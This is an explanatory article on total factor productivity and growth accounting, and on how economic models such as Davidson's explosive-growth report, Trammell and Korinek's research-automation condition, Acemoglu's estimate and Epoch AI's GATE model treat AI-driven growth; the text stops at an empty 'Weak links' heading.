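# Total factor productivity in models of AI-driven explosive growth

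## What total factor productivity measures

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount of output an economy produces per unit of capital and labour combined. Capital means the machines, buildings, software and other lasting assets that firms use in production, and labour means hours of work, adjusted for workers' skills. TFP rises when output grows faster than these inputs. Economists calculate TFP growth as the output growth left over after accounting for the growth of inputs, so they also call it the Solow residual, after Robert Solow.

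TFP is central to economic models of artificial intelligence. Some economists think AI could speed up growth far beyond anything in the historical record. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on the possibility called growth "explosive" if gross world product rises by more than 30% a year. In some models of such growth, AI automates research, which raises TFP. In others, TFP stays flat and output grows because machines and software produce more machines and software. Both kinds of model use the same accounting that statistical agencies apply to actual economies every year.

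### The growth-accounting identity

A production function is an equation that relates output to inputs. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α lies between zero and one and sets how strongly output responds to capital: 1% more capital raises output by about α percent. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output, a property called constant returns to scale.

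Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time turns each logarithm into a growth rate. With g_X for the growth rate of X, the result is g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L. Rearranged, it becomes the growth-accounting identity:

g_A = g_Y − α·g_K − (1−α)·g_L

In words, TFP growth equals output growth, minus capital growth weighted by α, minus labour growth weighted by 1−α.

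Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but they cannot observe α directly. In 1957, as Hulten recounts in *Total Factor Productivity* (2001), Solow showed how to infer the weights on capital and labour from prices. Suppose that markets are competitive and that firms hire capital until the last unit just pays for itself. The rental price of capital, r, then equals what one more unit adds to output, which in the Cobb-Douglas case is α·Y/K. Rearranging gives α = r·K/Y, which is capital's share of income. Solow's method works for production functions in general, with weights that change as income shares change, but it assumes that prices reflect what each input adds to output.

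A year before Solow, Moses Abramovitz did a similar calculation with simpler weights in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956). Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, US net national product per head roughly quadrupled, while combined capital and labour per head rose by only about 14%. Productivity therefore had to account for nearly all of the increase. Because economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz called its importance "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth".

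### A worked example: the United States in 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official American figures. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6% in 2025, while capital input grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. BLS weights each input by its share of total cost, averaged over the current and previous years, and calculates that combined inputs grew by 1.7%.

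If capital's weight is α, these numbers imply that α·2.7 + (1−α)·1.1 = 1.7, so α = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 and labour's weight is 0.625. BLS rounds each figure to one decimal place, so any capital weight from about 0.31 to 0.44 would fit the published numbers.

In the final step, subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 gives 0.9, but BLS reports TFP growth of 0.8%. Rounding also explains this difference. For example, output growth of 2.57% and input growth of 1.73% would round to 2.6% and 1.7% but leave a residual of 0.84%, which rounds to 0.8%. The figures are also preliminary, and for the latest year BLS builds capital input from six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90.

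News reports on productivity usually concern labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It rose by 2.2% in 2025, as output grew by 2.6% and hours by 0.4%. To connect labour productivity with TFP, BLS splits labour input into hours and labour composition, which measures changes in the workforce's age, education and sex. Subtracting hours growth from both sides of the identity then divides labour productivity growth into three parts.

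| Source of labour productivity growth, 2025 | Growth (%) | Weight | Contribution published by BLS (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour worked | 2.3 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | | 2.2 |

The published contributions sum to 2.1, and the missing tenth is again due to rounding. Growth in capital per hour, which economists call capital deepening, added slightly more to labour productivity in 2025 than TFP did. A firm that gives each employee a second machine of the same kind may well get more output per hour, but if the extra output only matches the cost of the extra machines, its TFP does not change.

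### What the residual contains besides technology

The measured residual, A, captures more than the state of technology. BLS describes it as the joint effect of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, reallocation of resources and other factors. The models in later sections mostly treat A as the state of technology.

The identity assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% more of every input yields exactly 1% more output. If it yielded 1.1%, input growth of 1.7% would add 0.17 percentage points to the residual without any new technique. Abramovitz suspected that something like this had happened in the United States, where a larger market allowed a finer division of labour. Market power causes a related problem because prices no longer reflect what inputs add to output. In theory, a shift in demand alone should leave the residual unchanged. The tests in *Invariance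 Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* show that the residual does change in many industries, apparently because of increasing returns and market power.

Reallocation raises output when workers or machines move to where they produce more. If a worker leaves a job in which an hour adds $20 of output for one in which it adds $30, TFP rises because output grows while total hours stay the same. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* cites an example from the economist Charles Jones, in which the US economy grew faster as declining discrimination let more women and Black workers into higher-level jobs. Efficiency gains come from better management and organisation with the same equipment. Measured TFP also moves with the business cycle, because firms leave machines idle in a slump while statisticians still count them as capital. Some economists adjust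 TFP for this.

Errors in measuring output or inputs can also distort measured TFP. Hulten imagines two economies that each make 100 units of a good. In the first, an inventor doubles the number of units that the same inputs can produce, while in the second, an inventor makes each unit twice as useful. The inhabitants gain equally, but a statistician who counts physical units will see TFP double in the first economy and stay the same in the second. Statistical agencies try to correct for quality but only partly succeed. Overstating inflation understates real output, and an official US commission concluded in 1996 that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year because it missed improvements in quality.

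This problem now arises with AI. An opinion piece published by the IMF (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training large models as a running expense rather than as investment. While a company is building a model, the model is therefore missing from measured output, which lowers measured TFP. Once the model is in use, it is missing from measured capital, so its contribution to output raises measured TFP.

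Better measurement of inputs usually shrinks the residual. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that with careful enough measurement it should nearly disappear, but Edward Denison reworked their figures and found that much of it remained. Statistical agencies have since adopted much of Jorgenson and Griliches's approach. In the industry accounts that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles with BLS (BEA 2026), output grew by 2.33% a year from 1997 to 2024. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points of this, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65. TFP in construction fell over the same period, and economists disagree about whether builders really became less efficient, regulation held them back or the statistics are wrong.

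In models of automated research, research raises A. But BLS counts research and development (R&D) as a capital asset, so it attributes a company's return on its own R&D to capital. Only the benefits that spill over to other companies remain in TFP. BLS estimated that the return and the spillovers each contributed 0.3 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 2024. Measured TFP can therefore miss a substantial part of what research adds to output.

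### How easily capital replaces labour

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is exactly one. This assumption matters little for a single year's accounts but a great deal for forecasts of explosive growth. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of capital. When σ is one, a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 10% more capital per worker, and the shares of income going to capital and labour do not change.

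A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, lets σ take other values. With equal weights on the two inputs it is

Y = A·(½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Capital and labour are gross substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above one, and gross complements if it is below one. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of highly substitutable inputs. A surgeon and an operating theatre are closer to complements, since a hospital with one surgeon gains little from a tenth theatre.

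The table shows output when labour stays at 1, A stays at 1 and capital grows.

| Capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, labour becomes the bottleneck and no amount of capital can more than double output, whereas if σ is 2, output keeps rising almost in step with capital. Capital's weight in growth accounting, which is its share of income, also changes. When capital reaches 100, that share has risen from one half to 91% if σ is 2, or fallen to 1% if σ is 0.5. An economist who kept using today's weight of 0.375 throughout such a change would badly misjudge the effect of adding capital.

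Nobody has a firm estimate of this elasticity for AI. The elasticity between AI and workers is the key parameter in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing economies, but the published estimates available for the model are for traditional capital.

Substitution also determines whether it matters which input a technology improves. In the equations above, A multiplies everything, so doubling A doubles output whatever the value of σ. Economists call such progress Hicks-neutral. Labour-augmenting progress makes only labour more effective. If B stands for labour's effectiveness, the Cobb-Douglas function becomes Y = K^α·(B·L)^(1−α), and the residual is g_A = (1−α)·g_B. With the 2025 weights, a technology that makes every hour of work 1% more effective raises TFP by 0.625%.

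In the Cobb-Douglas case, A and B differ only in label, since B^(1−α) enters the equation exactly as A does. Growth accounting cannot separate the two in practice either, as Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) note for their own data in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. When σ is not 1, the long-run difference is large. In the CES example, starting from one unit of each input, doubling labour's effectiveness raises output by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5. In the second case, further improvements soon add little because capital is the bottleneck, and output cannot exceed twice its starting level until firms build more of it.

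### Capital deepening for the buyer, TFP for the maker

Suppose a chip company finds a design that doubles the computing power of each chip at no extra cost. If statisticians measure its output in computing power, the company now produces twice as much from the same inputs, and its TFP doubles. A law firm buys as many chips as before, at the same price per chip, and runs AI software on them, so its computing capital doubles. If its extra output is worth what the extra computing capital would earn at market rates, growth accounting attributes the whole gain to capital deepening, and the law firm's TFP does not change.

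Bontadini and colleagues call the first of these gains the production effect and the second the use effect. The production effect is the TFP growth of the industry that makes the new capital, multiplied by the ratio of that industry's sales to GDP. The use effect is the growth of the new capital per hour worked, multiplied by that capital's share of national income. Suppose an AI hardware industry has sales of 1% of GDP and TFP growth of 20% a year. It then adds 0.2 percentage points to annual national TFP growth. If the equipment earns 2% of national income and grows by 20% a year relative to hours worked, capital deepening adds another 0.4 points to labour productivity growth, so two-thirds of the total gain in labour productivity is not counted in TFP.

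An important technology can add little to national TFP growth for a long time if the industry that makes it has a small weight in the economy. Between 1760 and 1800, British steam-engine makers' TFP grew by about 3% a year, but their sales were only 0.2% of GDP. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the production and use of steam engines together added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Computers had a faster start and a larger weight. From 1997 to 2024, the US computer and electronics industry accounted for about 1.5% of value added and, according to BEA, over a quarter of national TFP growth. In the industries that bought computers and software, the gains were counted mainly as a contribution from capital rather than as TFP growth.

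This division depends on accurate price statistics. If the agency's price index misses the doubling in computing power, the chip company appears to make the same product as before and the law firm appears to own the same capital. The law firm's extra output then has no recorded cause, so it shows up as TFP. BEA notes a similar possibility for AI today. Some AI reaches firms inside software they already pay for, and if nobody records it as an input, its effect will look like TFP growth in the industry that uses it.

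Imports complicate the accounts further. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that investment in IT and AI gave an outsized boost to US demand in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth, because American firms import much of the hardware. When a foreign factory makes the chips, productivity gains from making them count toward that country's TFP, and the United States records mostly capital deepening.

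Growth accounting also does not explain why firms invested in capital. New technology raises the return on investment, so part of capital deepening results from technical progress. Hulten illustrates this with an economy in which labour-augmenting progress raises output per worker by 0.06% a year and capital earns a third of income. Growth accounting would attribute 0.02 percentage points of that growth to capital and 0.04 to TFP, although output per worker would not grow at all without the new technology. For the United States from 1948 to 1966, Hulten calculated that the conventional residual accounted for 34% of output growth. When he included the investment induced by technical progress, the figure rose to 64%.

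## When automation makes growth explosive

New technology induces investment, which can pay for research as well as machines, and research produces more technology. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could strengthen this feedback loop enough to push annual growth of gross world product above 30%, his threshold for explosive growth, before 2100.

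### How the loop weakened and how AI could restore it

Until the late nineteenth century, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, families in rich countries had fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer and better educated rather than increasing the population, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

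Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, but people in rich countries have not been since 1880. AI systems that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, because more output would pay for more of these systems. They would also produce more ideas, which would raise output further. Davidson reasons that if this loop accelerated growth before 1880, it should do so again.

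The historical part of this argument rests on weak data. The economist Michael Kremer found support for it in five regions that had no contact 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. But five is a small sample, and Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people. Estimates of world output before 1500 are also so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant until about 1600 and then increased once, around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson finds the loop more convincing but gives some weight to the possibility of a single increase.

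He puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. To get this figure, he multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report he gives about 30%, which fits "more than 10%" but conveys a rather different degree of confidence. The economists in a survey he cites expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought growth above 5% unlikely. The survey did not ask them about AI or extreme outcomes.

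Some critics say that 30% growth is too far outside experience, since even China's catch-up growth never held above 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth in 1750. This weakens the objection but doesn't give a positive reason to expect 30%. Other critics distrust models in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. He thinks such models can describe growth well until physical limits intervene, much as Newton's mechanics works until objects approach the speed of light.

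Davidson gives more weight to the lack of early signs. William Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data for signs that information technology would soon cause explosive growth. Five were negative, and the other two suggested a date around 2100 if their trends continued. Davidson accepts this as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040. Regulation, scarce materials and slow physical experiments might also limit growth, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would keep it below 30% a year. He notes that some companies already grow that fast and that a single permissive country might be enough. He also says he spent little time on the question.

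### The research route

Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, so more research may not produce much more growth. Whether it does depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast AI expands research effort. Trammell and Korinek set out the condition in a few lines of algebra in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

They start from a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research raises TFP but steady growth needs ever more research effort. When people do the research, TFP growth is

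g_A ∝ A^(−β)·L^λ

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures returns to research effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. TFP growth stays constant only if the two forces cancel out, so that β·g_A = λ·g_L, or g_A = (λ/β)·g_L. Economists can therefore estimate λ/β by dividing the growth of technology by the growth of research effort.

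Now suppose that capital, including computers running AI, does research in place of people. With a fixed population and Cobb-Douglas production, the model becomes

g_A ∝ A^(−β)·K^ξ and Y ∝ A·K^α

where ξ is capital's exponent in research. If capital grows in line with output, K ∝ A·K^α. Dividing both sides by K^α gives K^(1−α) ∝ A, and therefore K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). When α is one third, a 1% rise in TFP eventually leads to 1.5% more capital. Substituting this into the research equation gives

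g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

If the exponent on A is positive, each advance in technology makes the next one come faster. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. The condition is

ξ/(1−α) > β

If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the inequality is reversed, growth slows unless the population grows. The derivation assumes that capital is a constant multiple of output, which is only approximately true when growth is accelerating, but Trammell has proved the same condition without that assumption.

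Once the condition is met, growth still takes time to become explosive in Davidson's sense. If e is the exponent on A and g is the current rate of TFP growth, TFP in the equations becomes infinite after 1/(e·g) years, which is 200 years when g is 1% a year and e is 0.5. Automating research would shorten this time by adding research effort, which would raise g at the outset.

When AI fully automates research, ξ equals λ, and dividing the condition by β gives (λ/β)/(1−α) > 1. With α at one third, λ/β must exceed two thirds. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the whole US economy. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimated about three fifths in 2024, after allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. In semiconductors, research staff grew a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a λ/β of about 5.

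| Estimate | λ/β | Research effort needed to maintain the growth rate after technology doubles | (λ/β)/(1−α), which must exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, US economy | 1/3 | 8 times as much | 0.5 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, adjusted for ability | 3/5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.9 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 1.15 times as much | 7.5 |

On both economy-wide estimates, automating research alone would not make growth hyperbolic, but it could still cause a long burst of faster growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world today, and the computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months.

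The semiconductor estimate is narrower than the other two. It assumes that chipmakers did not benefit from advances in other industries, and it covers only the efficiency of chips, which is one part of an economy's technology. It implies explosive growth in the whole economy only if research needs little besides better chips.

All three estimates also come from human research. AI systems might face lower obstacles, because a company can build one larger, well-integrated system instead of hiring many people who communicate slowly, and such a system could consider more combinations of ideas at once. Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment suits AI in one respect, since a company can copy its best model many times without lowering average quality. But a large number of researchers may not make up for their lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard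 model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates AI's efficiency (research output per unit of computing) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all), and only gains in efficiency resemble hiring more researchers.

The estimates also give only the ratio of λ to β. A ratio of one third could mean that both exponents are high or that both are very low. If both are close to zero, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the last one, adding researchers barely speeds up research. Automation would then push TFP growth towards a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek mention that growth could also be held back if research needs information that comes only from real economic activity, or if firms stop paying for innovations because rivals overtake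 them too quickly.

For AI software, estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of the threshold for explosive growth. If research effort grows only through better software, and doubles when the software's efficiency doubles, λ/β must exceed 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed to build a model of given ability. These range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold for the whole development process. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort triples each year, λ/β is between 0.8 and 2.1.

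People still do part of this research, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without additional people or computing. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they find that this effect has been increasing.

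### Explosive growth with flat TFP

The production route does not need research at all. If machines can do every job, output depends on capital alone and the production function becomes Y = A·K. Let s be the share of output that the economy invests and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital and output then both grow at the rate

g_Y = s·A − δ

Capital's share of income is now 100%, so growth accounting gives g_A = g_Y − g_K = 0. Output could grow by 30% a year with no TFP growth. Davidson uses this case to answer the objection that physical limits will eventually stop TFP growth, because even an economy that had reached those limits could keep adding machines.

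The level of A still matters. Suppose a dollar of capital yields 35 cents of output a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of capital wears out annually. Growth is then 0.25·0.35 − 0.05, or 3.75%. To reach 30% at the same investment rate, a dollar of capital would have to yield $1.40. Either machines would first have to become much more productive, which could raise measured TFP, or the economy would have to invest far more of its output. The economy could grow 30% a year with zero TFP growth only after one of these changes.

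If total factor productivity (A) keeps rising once machines do all the work, growth accelerates. When A rises at a steady rate for reasons outside the model, the growth rate climbs without limit but stays finite at every date. When capital also contributes to research, growth is hyperbolic for any positive ξ and any β, because 1/(1−α) grows without limit as α approaches one.

Land, minerals and energy complicate this picture because firms cannot simply build more of them. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource to a Cobb-Douglas production function. If machines substitute well enough for people, capital's share of income rises towards everything that does not go to the resource. Call that share ᾱ. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so g_Y = g_A + ᾱ·g_Y, which rearranges to

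g_Y = g_A/(1−ᾱ)

Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. If they earned exactly 5% in the automated economy, g_Y would equal g_A/0.05, so TFP growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20%. With today's capital share of about one third and a constant workforce, the same TFP growth supports only 1.5%. The 0.8% TFP growth that BLS reported for the United States in 2025 would correspond to 16% output growth in the automated economy, and growth accounting would attribute 15.2 points of that to capital.

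The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. With the investment and depreciation figures above, 20% growth requires each dollar of capital to yield a dollar of output a year. If the yield started at 35 cents and automation itself did not raise it, TFP growth of 1% a year would take more than a century to bring it to a dollar.

A fixed resource would limit growth more tightly if capital could not easily substitute for it. As machines multiplied, the resource's share of income would rise towards 100%, and output could grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to use the resource more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close, because the resource share is not clearly rising and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

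### Bottlenecks

Many economists object that these models assume away bottlenecks. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, enough capital can make up for a shortage of any other input, and in the Y = A·K economy there is no other input. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead model production as many tasks which are gross complements. Output then depends on the tasks people still have to do, however cheap the automated tasks become.

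The ceiling on output in such a model depends on how many tasks people must still do. Suppose machines take over nine tenths of the tasks people now do, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tenth, which then receives ten times as much labour. The ceiling rises tenfold if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. At 30% growth a year, a tenfold increase in output would take about nine years and a hundredfold increase about 18. Bottlenecks in this model therefore rule out endless acceleration but allow a period of explosive growth, provided that firms automate quickly and build enough capital. Davidson similarly argues that if care still required human workers, output of everything else could grow explosively until spending on care became a large share of GDP.

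He also thinks people may remove the bottlenecks, by automating the remaining tasks or reorganising work to do without them, but he admits that any answer is speculative. Weak-link models, covered in the next section, suggest that this would take longer.

The same problem can arise within AI research. Suppose two steps in building a model each use half the computing. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for one of them, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other step. They also warn that AI may become very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as quickly at other work. AI research could then accelerate sharply while TFP in the rest of the economy hardly changed.

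### Feedback across research sectors

The research condition above treats technology as a single quantity, but advances in one field often help researchers in another. Faster chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors linked in this way. It defines growth as explosive if it is faster than exponential, whether or not it reaches 30% a year.

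In their model, automation strengthens a technological loop between research sectors and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. To test for this, they use a matrix that records how much a 1% rise in each technology or type of capital raises the rate at which the economy adds to each of them. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than one. Suppose that in each of two sectors, 1% better technology speeds up that sector's own progress by 0.5% and the other's by 0.6%. Neither sector's growth would accelerate alone, because 0.5 is less than one, but growth in the two together accelerates because their dominant eigenvalue is 1.1.

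In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of other sectors, and the equations reach infinity within six years. The one-sector model helps to explain why partial automation can be enough. Suppose that capital takes over a share f of research tasks and the same share of labour's tasks in production. Capital's exponent in research is then f·λ, while labour's exponent in production falls to (1−α)·(1−f). The condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

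f·(λ/β) > (1−α)·(1−f)

With Bloom and colleagues' ratio of one third, f must exceed 67%. The threshold falls to 53% with Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of three fifths and to 12% with the semiconductor ratio of 5. The 12% threshold would apply only if returns to research across the whole economy were as high as they have been in semiconductors.

All three thresholds depend on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If machines do 12% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, a millionfold increase in computing raises total research effort about fivefold. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of computing can raise research effort by more than about 30%, even after human researchers move to the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. With complementary tasks, automating 12% of the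 work and then stopping would produce only a temporary boost, and sustained acceleration would require the automated share to keep rising.

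## What calibrated models predict

Economists forecast AI's effect on growth by calibrating models, which means setting their parameters using data and earlier studies. The results range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year to 23% growth in world output in 2027.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

One of the lowest forecasts, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, relies on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. According to the theorem, when a task becomes slightly cheaper, the whole economy's TFP rises by that task's share of GDP multiplied by the cost saving. If a task accounts for 2% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, firms can make the same output with 0.2% fewer inputs. Firms might also reorganise production around the cheaper task, but if they were already minimising costs, a small reorganisation adds almost nothing. Bontadini and colleagues' production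 effect uses the same weighting, with industries in place of tasks.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the tasks that AI might change within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, traces his share of affected tasks to two earlier studies. One found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and the other that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. With an average cost saving of about 14.4%, the TFP gain is

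0.20 · 0.23 · 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Most of this gap must come from the share of tasks that AI affects. Even if AI made Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks entirely free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6% over the decade, whereas Aghion and Bunel's figure adds up to about 7%. To reach 7%, AI would have to affect something like 40% of GDP and cut costs there by 17%. Their second estimate, based on a comparison with earlier technological revolutions, was 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

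Other forecasters have adapted the formula. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth*, allows for gradual adoption and links between industries, and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. A follow-up summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* puts the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States, and at 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates the same two factors as Acemoglu, but counts a whole job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. The economists Haskel and Corrado cite forecasts for labour productivity that range from Acemoglu's 0.12 points a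 year to 3.5. Acemoglu's figure is higher for labour productivity than for TFP because higher TFP also leads firms to invest more.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. His formula treats AI as a one-time reduction in the cost of some existing tasks. It doesn't let AI speed up research or machines build more machines, so it can't produce explosive growth whatever its inputs. Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for small changes. When a task becomes far cheaper, its share of GDP changes, and the outcome depends on how easily other tasks can substitute for it.

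### From computing power to automated tasks

In a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson modelled the feedback that Acemoglu's formula omits. The model centres on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. AI trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and software. That research increases effective compute further. The feedback comes through better chips and software rather than through economy-wide TFP. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

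The research group Epoch AI built a more detailed model of this kind, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). In it, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make people as well off as possible over time.

The planner first buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Let H be the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware buys, and let S be the efficiency of software. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(H·S) dollars. When Epoch AI calibrated the model, an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000, so H was roughly 10^18. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware improves only the chips that firms buy afterwards.

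GATE has no equation for TFP, and it leaves out productivity growth that has nothing to do with AI. Instead it applies the research equation of a semi-endogenous growth model to hardware and software separately:

g_H = θ_H·H^(−β_H)·I_H^(λ_H) and g_S = θ_S·S^(−β_S)·I_S^(λ_S)

Here, I is research spending, and θ sets how productive research is at the start. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures returns to research effort. In national accounts, a rise in H would appear mostly as TFP growth among chipmakers and as capital deepening everywhere else.

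The planner then divides effective compute between training AI, which determines what tasks it can do, and running it, which determines how many "digital workers" do them. Using more compute per task can partly replace training. In one example, using 100 times as much per task improves a model's abilities as much as ten times as much training.

Finally, digital workers, people, capital and a fixed factor such as land produce output, and the planner invests part of it in the next round of chips and research. Adjustment costs slow this loop. Chip factories and their suppliers take time to expand, so each unit of computing costs more when the world tries to buy a lot at once. Other kinds of capital also cost more to build quickly.

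*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. GATE produces these results even though it treats tasks as gross complements, with a default elasticity of substitution between labour tasks of about 0.61. At that elasticity, unlimited machine output on 30% of tasks can raise the combined output of all labour tasks to up to 2.5 times its original level if displaced workers move to the other 70%, which is enough for five years of growth at 20%.

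The model's default settings imply that output will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried to lower the predicted growth by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less; investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks; and workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation. Lowering the elasticity of substitution well below the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration within five years either.

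GATE's investment figures are harder to believe. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. Adding the first two changes lowers the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, because full automation could capture much of the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. But they also acknowledge that investors may know of something the model leaves out. Since the early growth depends on this investment, the mismatch is reason to doubt the model's dates.

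The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and praised its treatment of hardware and software. His main criticism was that it holds the elasticity of substitution constant. AI that now makes experienced staff more valuable by doing their routine work might later replace or supervise them, which he thought could significantly alter the results. He also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and the harms that AI companies do not pay for. He questioned its assumption that larger models need less computing to do a given task, since the largest models usually cost the most to run. Epoch AI says in its documentation that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It describes the numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns, and warns that the software sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice.

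### Weak links

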